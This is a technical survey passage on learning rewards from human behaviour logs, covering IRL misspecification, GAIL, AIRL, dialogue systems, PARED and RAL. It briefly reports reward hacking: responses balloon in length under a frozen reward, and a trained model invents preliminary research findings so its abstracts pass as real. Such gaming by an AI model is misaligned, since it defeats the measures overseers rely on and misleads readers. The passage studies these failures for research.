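Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem mathematically. They treat a model of behaviour as a function that turns a reward into a policy. Let $g$ be the function that describes how people really behave and $f$ the one that the algorithm assumes. If people's true reward is $R^*$, the algorithm observes $g(R^*)$ and looks for a reward $R_h$ that would produce the same behaviour under its own assumption:

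$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

The assumption is robust to this misspecification if every $R_h$ that satisfies the equation is close enough to $R^*$. Skalse and Abate considered two standards of closeness. The looser requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
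|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any in which the best actions remain the most likely | Only a wrong value of $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The position-bias example satisfies the condition for Boltzmann rationality in the middle column. A gets most of the clicks in both orders, so the inferred reward correctly favours A, though it gets the strength of the preference wrong. But if users preferred A by only 70% to 30%, A would get 49% of the clicks with B on top, and the inferred reward would wrongly favour B. With this amount of bias, the inferred reward favours A in both orders only if at least about 71% of users' unbiased choices go to A.

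When outcomes are uncertain, misjudging preference strength can lead to the wrong choice, because the best choice depends on the relative sizes of the reward gaps between options. Position bias changes those relative sizes by enlarging some gaps and shrinking others, whereas a wrong $\beta$ scales all the gaps equally.

All these results assume that the algorithm has the right discount factor and transition probabilities. If either is wrong, none of the standard models guarantees even the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate wrote in 2023 that nearly correct values would presumably lead to nearly correct rewards, but left the question open.

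### How small errors can have large effects

Skalse and Abate's 2024 follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. Two rewards that rank all policies identically are at distance 0, and two that rank them in opposite orders are at distance 1. Most pairs of unrelated rewards are close to 0.5. If the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, inference with the standard behavioural models is not guaranteed to produce a reward less than 0.5 from the true one.

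Their explanation uses an environment with three states, which could be a list of results, an overview page and an answer page. From the list, the user can go directly to the answer or open the overview first. Suppose that opening the overview is worth 3 to users and every other step is worth 0, so the longer route is better by 3. The users' discount factor is 0.95, but the algorithm assumes 0.90. Now consider a different reward function that gives 93 for opening the overview and −100 for continuing to the answer. The algorithm calculates the value of the longer route as

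$$93 - 0.90 \times 100 = 3,$$

so this reward fits the log just as well as the true one. But at the users' own discount factor, the longer route is worth $93 - 0.95 \times 100 = -2$, and the reward favours the direct route. The algorithm could explain every click and still get the users' preference backwards.

Discount factors are hard to measure, and Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. But their result is about the worst case, and this example needs strange rewards, since few users would gain 93 from opening a page and lose 100 by leaving it. If no single reward could be larger than 10, the wrong discount factor could change the comparison by at most 0.5, which isn't enough to reverse a preference of 3. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restriction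 doesn't exclude the true reward.

Small errors in the observed behaviour cause a related problem, which restricting the size of rewards doesn't solve. Someone with a very slight preference for A and someone with a very slight preference for B behave almost identically under the Boltzmann model, even though their rewards rank the policies in opposite orders. Neither person cares much, but Skalse and Abate proved that even among rewards of a fixed overall size, some pairs are far apart and still lead to almost the same behaviour.

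An operator can still answer some questions from a log that doesn't determine the reward. Rawat and Rust describe work by economists showing that some predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward that fits the data, while others depend heavily on the researcher's assumptions. The operator may therefore be able to predict how people will respond to a particular redesign without knowing exactly what they want.

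### Could an algorithm learn the biases too?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, an algorithm cannot learn from the data both how people choose and what they want. This matters because any fixed model of human behaviour will be somewhat wrong, and learning the model from the data would otherwise be a natural alternative. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy $\pi$ and includes all the person's biases. Their argument has five steps.

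1. Behaviour reveals only what the planner and the reward produce together. Even someone who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation would know only that $p(R) = \pi$.
2. Any reward function can be half of a pair that fits. For any $R$, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$.
3. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as a pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. A program for any pair that fits can also generate $\pi$, by applying the planner to the reward, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. The absurd pairs in the table below need only a few lines more than that.
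4. Reversing both halves of a pair leaves the behaviour and the simplicity almost unchanged. If someone pursues $R$ with planner $p$, the same behaviour could come from someone who wants the opposite of $R$ and plans in the opposite way.
5. The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complex than the absurd ones.

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for a search user |
|---|---|---|
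| Ignores the reward and outputs the observed behaviour | Zero everywhere | The user wants nothing and clicks by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the user does, 0 for anything else | The user wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the user does, 0 for anything else | The user dislikes everything they do and always chooses it anyway |

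The second step alone would not be very worrying, because scientists often face theories that fit the data equally well, and they usually choose the simplest. The third and fourth steps rule out that solution. Both require a programming language in which basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing the reward's sign, take little code. This seems reasonable, although one could invent a language where it was false. Including a program's running time in the measure of simplicity doesn't change the outcome.

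Armstrong and Mindermann present the fifth step only as a conjecture. Their main reason is that a reasonable account of a person would have to specify how strong each bias is in every situation. For example, researchers have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

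If the conjecture is wrong, favouring simpler explanations may rule out the absurd pairs, but it won't distinguish a reasonable pair from its reverse. A user who types "change tap washer" might want to stop the drip, or might want the drip to continue and be acting against that goal. Testing the two explanations on new behaviour doesn't help, because they always make the same predictions.

This makes the problem worse than ordinary reward ambiguity. Cao and colleagues propose resolving that ambiguity by observing the same people in two different environments, but this works only if the planner is known. If it isn't, the reversed pair fits the behaviour in both environments.

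### Assuming that people are roughly rational

Nobody would seriously propose that the user wants the tap to drip. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and point out that people routinely judge what others want and what mistakes they make, often reaching the same conclusions. They infer that people must share some assumptions about what is reasonable, and that these were not learned from observing behaviour. An algorithm would need similar assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative.

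Such an assumption can be quite mild. Correcting for position bias required one because the clicks alone were also consistent with users who enjoy opening whatever is on top. The operator has to assume that a page's value doesn't depend on where the search engine lists it. Few people would object to that, and together with swapping the order of the pages and modelling the bias, it is enough to recover the 80–20 preference.

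Myopia is harder to identify. Someone who reads a quick tip instead of the full guide may be short-sighted, or they may be in a hurry and have chosen sensibly. An operator who assumes short-sightedness would move the guide up the page, while one who assumes haste would leave the tip where it is. The log is consistent with both explanations, and assuming that people are roughly rational doesn't determine which is right.

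Occasionally the setting makes the reward obvious, so researchers can infer people's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that servers get a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on what the players might believe, the researchers could use their choices of where to serve to infer how they thought each direction affected their chances. The reward is rarely this obvious for people using search engines and AI assistants.

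### Learning biases across many tasks

A person may want different things on different occasions but pursue them in the same way. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to use this by learning one planner from thousands of tasks. They simulated 12 kinds of user on 14×14 grids, each with seven squares that gave positive or negative rewards. Six had no random noise: a perfect planner, a myopic one, one overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would take them, and two who valued immediate rewards too highly. The other six were the same users with Boltzmann noise.

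The learned planner was a neural network whose structure imitates a planning algorithm. In one version, Shah and colleagues trained it on 7,000 tasks with known rewards and used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In another version, with no known rewards, they first trained it to imitate simulated perfect planners, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the users' behaviour. They then planned perfectly with each inferred reward and calculated how much of the maximum true reward this earned. They also tested how well each method predicted users' moves on new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

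| Method | Reward earned, average of 12 users | Reward earned, perfect planner | Reward earned, Boltzmann user | Moves predicted, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network assuming optimal behaviour | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% | 61.3% |
| Network assuming Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner, no rewards known | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% | 63.6% |
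| The same without the initial training | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning, assuming optimal behaviour | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% | 25.7% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming a fixed one, even without any known rewards. But for overconfident users with Boltzmann noise, assuming Boltzmann rationality earned 84.1%, compared with 79.2% for the planner trained on known rewards.

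The neural network was less accurate than an exact planning algorithm, which earned 98.1% for perfect planners, and Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. This is true for the noise-free users, but the exact algorithm did very badly with most of the noisy ones, and real users are surely more like those.

Without the initial training, the method no longer assumes that the user is roughly rational. The planner and reward it learned then predicted the perfect planner's moves better than any other method in the table, but the inferred reward was almost worthless. Exact planning produced the best reward for that user but the worst predictions. These results are a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's point, and they suggest that an inferred reward can predict clicks well and still be wrong.

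An operator who has only a log could use just the version that doesn't need known rewards. Even that version assumes that people plan the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a very strong assumption because people may have special habits for particular tasks. For example, someone might compare several pages before buying a boiler but open the first result when buying a washer.

People also change with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on inferring rewards from uncertain or suboptimal people assumes that their policy stays fixed. The paper instead tries to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. Users of AI assistants gradually learn what to ask for. A user who stops requesting summaries may have lost interest in them, or may have learned that the assistant writes poor ones.

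### Evidence beyond behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate another approach with a game of poker. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confident manner, that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code might show whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Researchers can't inspect a human search user this way, and even with a program they would have to assume that a variable with a name like "probability of winning" really represents that probability.

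Researchers can also intervene in how people make their choices. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who pay attention to only some features of a task when they demonstrate it to a robot. The researchers ask for more demonstrations and tell the person which neglected features to attend to. The algorithm then treats each demonstration as reliable evidence only about the features the person was attending to. An operator who has only a log can't give such instructions, but could apply the same idea by giving less weight to choices between results whose differences were not visible on screen.

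Typing a message to an AI assistant is also behaviour, even when the message states what the user wants and so seems to be more direct evidence. A reversed planner could produce "that's not what I meant" as easily as a click. Taking the message at face value requires assuming that people usually mean what they write when they are trying to get help, which is much easier to defend than assuming that they open the best result.

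## Adversarial reward learning without user feedback

Maximum-entropy IRL needs a complete list of states and transitions, which nobody has for a search engine or an AI assistant. Adversarial learning uses samples instead. It trains a policy that produces behaviour (the generator) against a model that learns to tell that behaviour from recorded human behaviour (the discriminator). "Adversarial" refers to this contest, not to hostile users. Nobody has to rate anything, because the operator already knows which behaviour came from the log and which came from the generator.

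### The adversarial loop

Training repeats four steps.

1. The generator acts, which produces a batch of states and actions.
2. The discriminator trains on this batch and an equal amount of recorded behaviour. For each state and action it outputs $D$, an estimate of the probability that the behaviour came from a person.
3. A formula turns $D$ into a reward for each generated action.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the generator so that it earns more reward.

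Suppose that people on a certain results page open a result 70% of the time and rewrite the query 30% of the time, while the generator does the reverse. In 100 human visits and 100 generated visits, 70 people and 30 generated users open a result. The best estimate of the probability that an opened result came from a person is therefore 0.7. In general, if people take an action with probability $p_H$ and the generator takes it with probability $p_G$, the best discriminator outputs

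$$D = \frac{p_H}{p_H + p_G}.$$

Training leads to this value because it maximises $p_H \ln D + p_G \ln(1-D)$, and the derivative, $p_H/D - p_G/(1-D)$, is zero there.

One common reward is $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$. This is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, for opening a result and −0.85 for rewriting the query, so the generator starts opening results more often. When it opens them half the time, the reward for opening is $\ln(0.7/0.5)$, or 0.34. When it opens them 70% of the time, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for both actions, and both rewards are zero, so they no longer push the generator to change.

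Researchers convert $D$ into a reward in several ways.

| Reward | $D = 0.7$ | $D = 0.5$ | $D = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ | 0.85 | 0 | −0.85 |
| $\ln D$ | −0.36 | −0.69 | −1.20 |
| $-\ln(1-D)$ | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| $D$ | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

All four rank single actions in the same order, but they can affect whole sessions differently. $\ln D$ gives a negative reward at every step, so the generator may increase its total reward by stopping early. Since $-\ln(1-D)$ and $D$ give positive rewards, the generator may instead benefit from continuing for longer than a person would.

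### Matching behaviour without keeping a reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the best-known version of this loop, usually called GAIL. Its objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{people}}[\ln D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ln(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to increase the first two terms and the generator's policy $\pi$ to decrease them. $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the generator's choices, and the weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly training favours varied behaviour.

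GAIL compares how often people and the generator reach each state and take each action there, giving less weight to later visits. With the best discriminator, the objective measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and $\ln 2$, or 0.69, if they do not overlap. For the 70–30 and 30–70 choices above, the divergence is 0.08.

No log contains every reasonable action in every state. Ho and Ermon point out that matching the data exactly would stop the generator from doing anything missing from the data, even if it was missing only because the sample was small. A discriminator with limited flexibility partly avoids this because it has to give similar scores to similar behaviour.

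GAIL does little to help an operator learn what users value. If training succeeds, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every input, so the reward that guided the generator is lost. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduces AIRL, which is designed to retain that reward.

### How AIRL keeps a reward

AIRL builds the generator's own probability into the discriminator:

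$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Only $f$ has to be learned from the data. In the example, the best discriminator has $f = \ln 0.7$ for opening a result and $f = \ln 0.3$ for rewriting the query. When the generator matches people's behaviour, $D$ falls to 0.5 as before, but $f$ keeps these values. They differ by 0.85, which is the strength of preference the Boltzmann formula gives for a 70–30 split.

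This isn't yet a useful reward, because $f$ is just the logarithm of how often people take each action. As Rawat and Rust warn, such a reward always fits and explains nothing. It also mixes the value of the current page with the value of whatever the user can do next. AIRL therefore splits $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The first part, $g$, is the reward for being in a state. The $h$ terms have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb the ambiguity that would otherwise end up in $g$.

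Consider again the user who moves between a results list and an article, with $\gamma = 0.5$. Suppose each step that starts on the article is worth 1 and each step that starts on the list is worth nothing. A user who follows the maximum-causal-entropy model then chooses the article 62% of the time from either page, so $f$ is $\ln 0.62 = -0.47$ for choosing the article and $\ln 0.38 = -0.97$ for choosing the list. Three of the four possible steps are enough to find the reward:

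$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{list to article:}\quad & g_L + 0.5h_A - h_L = -0.47\\
\text{list to list:}\quad & g_L - 0.5h_L = -0.97\\
\text{article to article:}\quad & g_A - 0.5h_A = -0.47
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that $h_A$ is 1 higher than $h_L$. Subtracting the second from the third then gives $g_A - g_L = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$, which is the true difference in reward. A shaped reward would have to depend on which page comes next, and $g$ can't do that because it depends only on the current page.

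Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant, but only under several conditions.

- The true reward depends only on the state. If typing a query takes more effort than clicking, the reward depends on the action too, and the guarantee fails.
- Each action leads to one known next state. An AI assistant that can answer the same question in different ways doesn't meet this condition.
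- The transitions mix states enough to separate the value of the current state from the value of the next one. A site where lists lead only to articles and articles lead only to lists would fail, but letting users stay on a page can fix this.
- People choose as the maximum-causal-entropy model assumes, with the discount factor that the algorithm uses. If the algorithm in the example assumed 0.9 instead of 0.5, it would infer a difference of 0.56 instead of 1.

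Under these conditions, the operator can redesign the site and calculate how the same users would behave. Fu and colleagues also proved a converse, that a learned reward must depend only on the state if it is to stay correct under every possible change of transitions. AIRL therefore relies on an assumption about users' rewards, rather than new evidence from their behaviour, to remove the shaping ambiguity.

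In tests on small random MDPs with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward. AIRL also copied behaviour about as well as GAIL in an unchanged environment and did much better when the environment changed. Fu and colleagues took the demonstrations from policies they had trained on the true reward, so the results are little evidence of how AIRL would perform with human users, whose choices may not fit the model.

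### Why human errors earn a reward

A discriminator detects whether behaviour is typical of people, not whether it is good. Suppose people mistakenly open a misleading advert 30% of the time, and the generator has learned to do so only 10% of the time. The best discriminator outputs $0.3/(0.3+0.1) = 0.75$ for opening the advert, which gives a reward of 1.10. This reward pushes the generator to make the mistake more often, even though it was doing better than people by making it less often.

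Helpful actions that people rarely take cause the opposite problem. If the generator takes a helpful shortcut half the time and people take it only 1% of the time, the reward for taking it is $\ln(0.01/0.5)$, or −3.9. With GAIL, training ends only when the generator takes the shortcut and opens the advert as often as people do.

AIRL can do better if people's errors are random. Opening the advert is then less common than opening the right result, so it gets a lower $f$, and a policy that only maximises the recovered reward will avoid it. But if most people open the advert because of position bias, AIRL gives it a higher $f$, as if they preferred it. The next section covers adversarial methods that give less weight to recorded behaviour that is probably poor.

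### Rewards from recorded conversations

Between 2018 and 2023, several groups applied adversarial learning to dialogue systems, most of which handled tasks such as finding a restaurant or booking a hotel. Researchers had usually trained such systems using a hand-written reward, with a small penalty for each turn and a large bonus for meeting the user's goal. This works in a simulation, where the goal is part of the program, but real users don't list everything they want.

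The generator in these studies takes the role of the system, and the recorded behaviour comes from the people who replied to users. The learned reward therefore measures how closely the system's replies resemble theirs. It reflects what users wanted only to the extent that those people helped users get it. Inferring users' own rewards requires a generator that imitates the user, as in the work on simulated user logs covered later.

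Liu and Lane (2018), in *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, trained on 1,612 dialogues from a public restaurant-search collection. Their discriminator took a whole dialogue as input and estimated the probability that a human agent had conducted it successfully. This estimate was the dialogue system's only reward, given at the end of each conversation with a simulated user. After 6,000 conversations, the system's success rate was 7.4% higher than the initial model's, which had only learned to imitate the dialogues. A hand-written reward produced a gain of 4.2%.

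The method still needed labelled data. Liu and Lane first trained the discriminator on 500 successful dialogues and 500 random ones, identifying the successes by checking each dialogue against the user's goal. They note that this information is usually unavailable unless someone asks the users. With 100 labelled successes, the resulting rewards were no use for training, and 250 brought no clear improvement.

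The discriminator also gave low rewards to later conversations that could be just as good as its examples of success but looked different, because some of those examples came from an early version of the system. This mismatch between training examples and new cases is called covariate shift. Liu and Lane addressed it by having the simulated users give positive feedback 10% or 20% of the time and adding those conversations to the examples of success. This raised the success rate, but it relies on explicit feedback.

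In *Dialogue Generation*, Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018) applied AIRL to conversation without a task. They trained on about 157,000 short dialogues from the scripts of more than 600 films. Their reward model scored each word of a reply. Paid annotators compared the system's replies with those of four other systems.

| Compared with | AIRL reply better | Neither better | Other reply better |
|---|---|---|---|
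| Model trained only to predict replies | 44% | 29% | 27% |
| Model with random variables for more varied replies | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| Earlier adversarial model | 47% | 25% | 28% |
| Adversarial model with an entropy term | 36% | 37% | 27% |

The annotators often disagreed with one another. In a separate test, they rated 59% of the AIRL replies as unusable, compared with 70% for the earlier adversarial model. Adding only an entropy term to that model also lowered the figure to 59%, so the more elaborate reward made little difference on this measure.

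The method needed no ratings for training, but its data was dialogue that screenwriters wrote to entertain an audience. In one test example, a character asks whether a man is a fraud, and the scripted reply is "how would you ever know?" A question-answering system trained on such data could get a high reward for evasive replies.

### Scoring each turn

A single reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which turns helped. In *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (GDPL), Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019) therefore used a version of AIRL that scores every turn. They trained it on MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,483 conversations in which one person played a tourist with assigned goals and another played the agent. Without using success labels, GDPL raises the scores of turns that are common in these conversations and lowers the scores of turns that are common in conversations generated by the policy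 being trained.

| Method | Success with a rule-based simulated user | Success with a neural simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 59.1% | 18.3% |
| Liu and Lane's method | 61.2% | 16.4% |
| GDPL, with all reward given at the end | 76.4% | not tested |
| GDPL | 86.5% | 19.7% |
| Human agents in MultiWOZ | 75.0% | not applicable |

GDPL's lead with the rule-based user is more impressive because the hand-written reward used the simulated user's actual goal. The learned reward also tracked success fairly well, averaging a total of 11.2 for successful conversations and −71.6 for failed ones. When paid raters compared the two systems on task success, they preferred GDPL in 59 of 100 comparisons and the system with the hand-written reward in 10.

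The human agents made bookings that met the tourists' requirements more often than GDPL did (95% against 84%), so their lower success rate doesn't mean that they were worse at the job. Takanobu and colleagues suggest that the people playing tourists sometimes forgot to ask for all the information on their list, which counted as a failure.

Almost all of GDPL's advantage disappeared with the neural simulated user. Takanobu and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's unreasonable replies, which is plausible because every method did badly with it. But real users can be unreasonable too, and the large difference between the two simulators makes it hard to predict how any of these systems would do with real people.

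### What the adversarial part contributes

Training two models against each other is often unstable. In *Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2020) split the training into two stages. In the first stage, a temporary generator produced fake pairs of dialogue states and system actions, without holding any conversations, and the discriminator learned to distinguish them from real pairs in MultiWOZ. To make the task harder, they also included real states paired with the wrong action and fakes from earlier in training. In the second stage, they discarded the generator, stopped training the discriminator and used its output as a fixed reward.

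This let them train the dialogue system with a wider range of reinforcement learning algorithms, including ones that reuse old data. With one such algorithm, the system learned faster and succeeded more often than with a hand-written reward alone. However, the final reward was the sum of $\ln D$ and the hand-written reward, which gave 80 points for success and subtracted 40 for failure. At $D = 0.5$, the learned part subtracts only 0.69 points per turn. So the experiment shows that a learned reward can add useful detail to a hand-written one, but not that the learned reward can replace it.

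In *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?*, Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues (2023) investigated what GDPL gains from comparing human and generated behaviour. They removed the comparison, so the reward model learned only to give high scores to turns in MultiWOZ. The dialogue system then repeated itself, for example by suggesting the same restaurant again and again. Each suggestion resembled something a human agent had said, so it earned another positive reward.

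The comparison stops this because a repeated turn soon becomes more common in the generated conversations than in the human ones, which lowers its score. But the comparison also causes mode collapse, in which a generator settles on a few kinds of behaviour. After about 10 rounds of training, GDPL's success rate began to fall because the system increasingly ended conversations by telling users that nothing matched their request.

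Shimoyama and colleagues replaced the adversarial comparison with two simpler parts. They trained the reward model to tell human turns from random combinations of states and actions, and they gave the dialogue system a penalty of 30,000 for repeating itself. This version avoided mode collapse and succeeded more often than GDPL in conversations with the rule-based simulated user. In this case, much of the benefit of adversarial learning seems to have come from preventing repetition, which a simple rule can also do. The method still needed the MultiWOZ conversations, in which the people playing agents were trying to help.

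### PARED: a reward with readable features

Modern language models can generate fluent replies without adversarial training, so recent work uses adversarial training to refine them. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, a method designed to produce a reward that people can inspect. PARED describes each response by eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of five topics, and the length. A separate language model provides the two scores.

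The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, and the reward is $\ln D$. Once the averages of all these quantities match between the demonstrations and the model's responses, the discriminator can do no better than chance. PARED is therefore close to the feature matching of Ziebart and colleagues, and it can't learn anything about good responses that the features don't capture.

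The main experiment used 4,000 responses as demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children. PARED could fit a separate reward for each audience because the audience of each response was known, whereas a search log usually doesn't show whether the user is a child.

Wiliński and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model. Another AI model compared the trained versions' responses with the original model's. The win rates below exclude ties.

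| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 79.0% |
| Copying, then maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
| Copying, then learning to prefer demonstrations to the model's own responses | 82.0% |
| Copying, then PARED | 85.8% |

Learning how the features combine in good responses made the model better than copying alone, while maximising the two quality scores made it worse. With Google's Gemma 3-4B, however, maximising the two scores after copying gave a win rate of 75.9%, compared with 61.8% for PARED.

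The readable features helped diagnose a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to capture. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator once and froze it, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or parts of words), while the demonstrations averaged 532. The fitted reward gave positive weight to length. By the end, a demonstration received a higher reward than one of the model's responses in only about 8% of random pairings, but the win rate was just 58.1%.

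Refitting the discriminator during training kept responses at about 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% in the table. With length removed from the features, freezing the discriminator made little difference (83.7% against 84.6%). The comparison with current behaviour therefore matters most when the reward contains something the model can easily exploit. It similarly stopped repetition in GDPL.

A reward that separates demonstrations from a model's responses may still be poor at ranking those responses. In another test, the discriminators were fairly good at distinguishing demonstrations from the responses of a different model, GPT-OSS-20B. But when they were used to pick the best of 16 responses from that model, their choice beat a random alternative only 58.2% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues think the 16 responses were often too similar for the choice to matter much.

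Despite the paper's title, the experiments used no human demonstrations. GPT-5.1 wrote the responses in the main experiment, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote those in a second one. In practice, PARED would need good responses from human experts or a stronger AI model, as well as a way to score helpfulness, and ordinary users' logs provide neither.

### RAL: a reward from reference answers

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, let the discriminator find its own features. The discriminator in their method, RAL, is a language model called the judge. It estimates the probability that an answer came from a set of reference answers. A second language model writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer. The judge sees only the answer, and its estimate is the second model's reward.

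A judge could easily learn superficial signs, such as length or formatting. Bou and colleagues expected the model to copy these quickly, so the judge would have to learn deeper differences. They first tested this on three tasks where a program could check the answers, but RAL didn't train on the program's results. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, writing code that combines given numbers to reach a target, and working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure.

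| Task | Reward from the checking program | RAL, judge the same size as the model | RAL, larger judge | Copying reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.9 | 0.5 |
| Reaching a target number | 85.8 | 71.8 | 87.8 | 44.9 |
| Molecular formulas | 67.9 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 94.5 |

The scores are out of 100. With a large enough judge, RAL matched or beat training with the checking program, though it also trained for longer. This may be partly because the program marked most wrong answers as equally bad, while the judge tended to give higher scores to answers that were nearly right. Copying failed at multiplication because the references contained the results without any working, but it was the best method for molecular formulas.

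These results are strong evidence that a discriminator can recover a hidden standard of correctness from examples. However, every reference answer was correct, so resembling the references meant being correct. A program calculated the products. GPT-5.5 wrote the solutions to the target-number problems, and a program then removed any that failed. Bou and colleagues didn't test references with the kinds of errors that ordinary users make.

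Bou and colleagues also tested RAL on writing whose quality no program can check. One experiment used 5,000 published biomedical abstracts as references but asked the model only for a plausible research abstract. With RAL, nearly all of the model's abstracts became biomedical, and they remained varied. For comparison, they trained a model with a fixed judge that had been told the real abstracts were biomedical. That model's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters.

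The last experiment used titles and abstracts of research grants from the US National Institutes of Health. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in a biomedical field saw one real and one generated abstract and tried to pick the generated one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time when the generated abstract came from the model trained with RAL, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Their error rate was 44% for the same model before RAL and 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of three leading models. Five AI judges chose wrongly less often, 35% of the time.

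The abstracts fooled experts, which shows that they looked real but not that the proposed research was good. Bou and colleagues observed that later abstracts built their hypotheses on preliminary findings, as real applications do. But the model had received only the title of each grant, so it must have invented those findings. A judge that compares abstracts with real ones can reward this, because convincing invented findings make an abstract look more real than admitting that there are no results yet.

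RAL needs no ratings or examples of reasoning, but it needs a collection of answers worth imitating. For the abstracts, these answers came from scientists whose work had been published in journals or funded by a government agency. An AI assistant's log lacks such a collection because it mixes the assistant's own helpful and unhelpful answers, with no labels to tell them apart.

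## Separating better from worse behaviour in the same data

A log mixes the sessions of skilled and unskilled users, and a method that treats them alike learns the average. Suppose a results page offers a repair guide and a misleading advert, and everyone who visits it wants to fix a tap. Skilled users make 40% of the visits and open the guide 90% of the time. The other users open it only 40% of the time. The guide's share of all visits is

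$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.60.$$

A generator that matches this log opens the guide 60% of the time, although neither group opens it at that rate. AIRL would infer a preference of 0.41 for the guide, whereas the skilled users' choices alone imply 2.20.

In *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) trained AIRL only on suboptimal demonstrations of a simulated four-legged robot walking. The learned policy improved at first and then got worse, which they attribute to AIRL settling on the average return of all the demonstrations.

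### Weighting behaviour by its quality

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, introduced two adversarial methods, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, that use confidence scores. The score $c(x)$ is the probability that a recorded state and action, together called $x$, came from the optimal policy and not from a worse one. If $p(x)$ is how common $x$ is in the data and $\alpha$ is the share of optimal behaviour, Bayes' rule gives

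$$p_{\text{optimal}}(x) = \frac{c(x)\,p(x)}{\alpha}.$$

Here, the skilled users stand in for the optimal policy. Of every 100 visits, 60 end at the guide, and 36 of those come from skilled users, so opening the guide has a score of 36/60 = 0.6. The other 40 end at the advert, and 4 of those come from skilled users, so opening the advert has a score of 4/40 = 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.4$, multiplying the guide's share of all visits by its score and dividing by $\alpha$ gives a weighted share of $0.6 \times 0.6/0.4 = 0.9$, which is how often skilled users open it.

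2IWIL needs scores for only part of the data. It trains a classifier on them to predict the missing scores, and then runs GAIL with each recorded action weighted by its score. The discriminator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\!\left[\frac{c(x)}{\alpha}\ln D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ln(1-D(x))].$$

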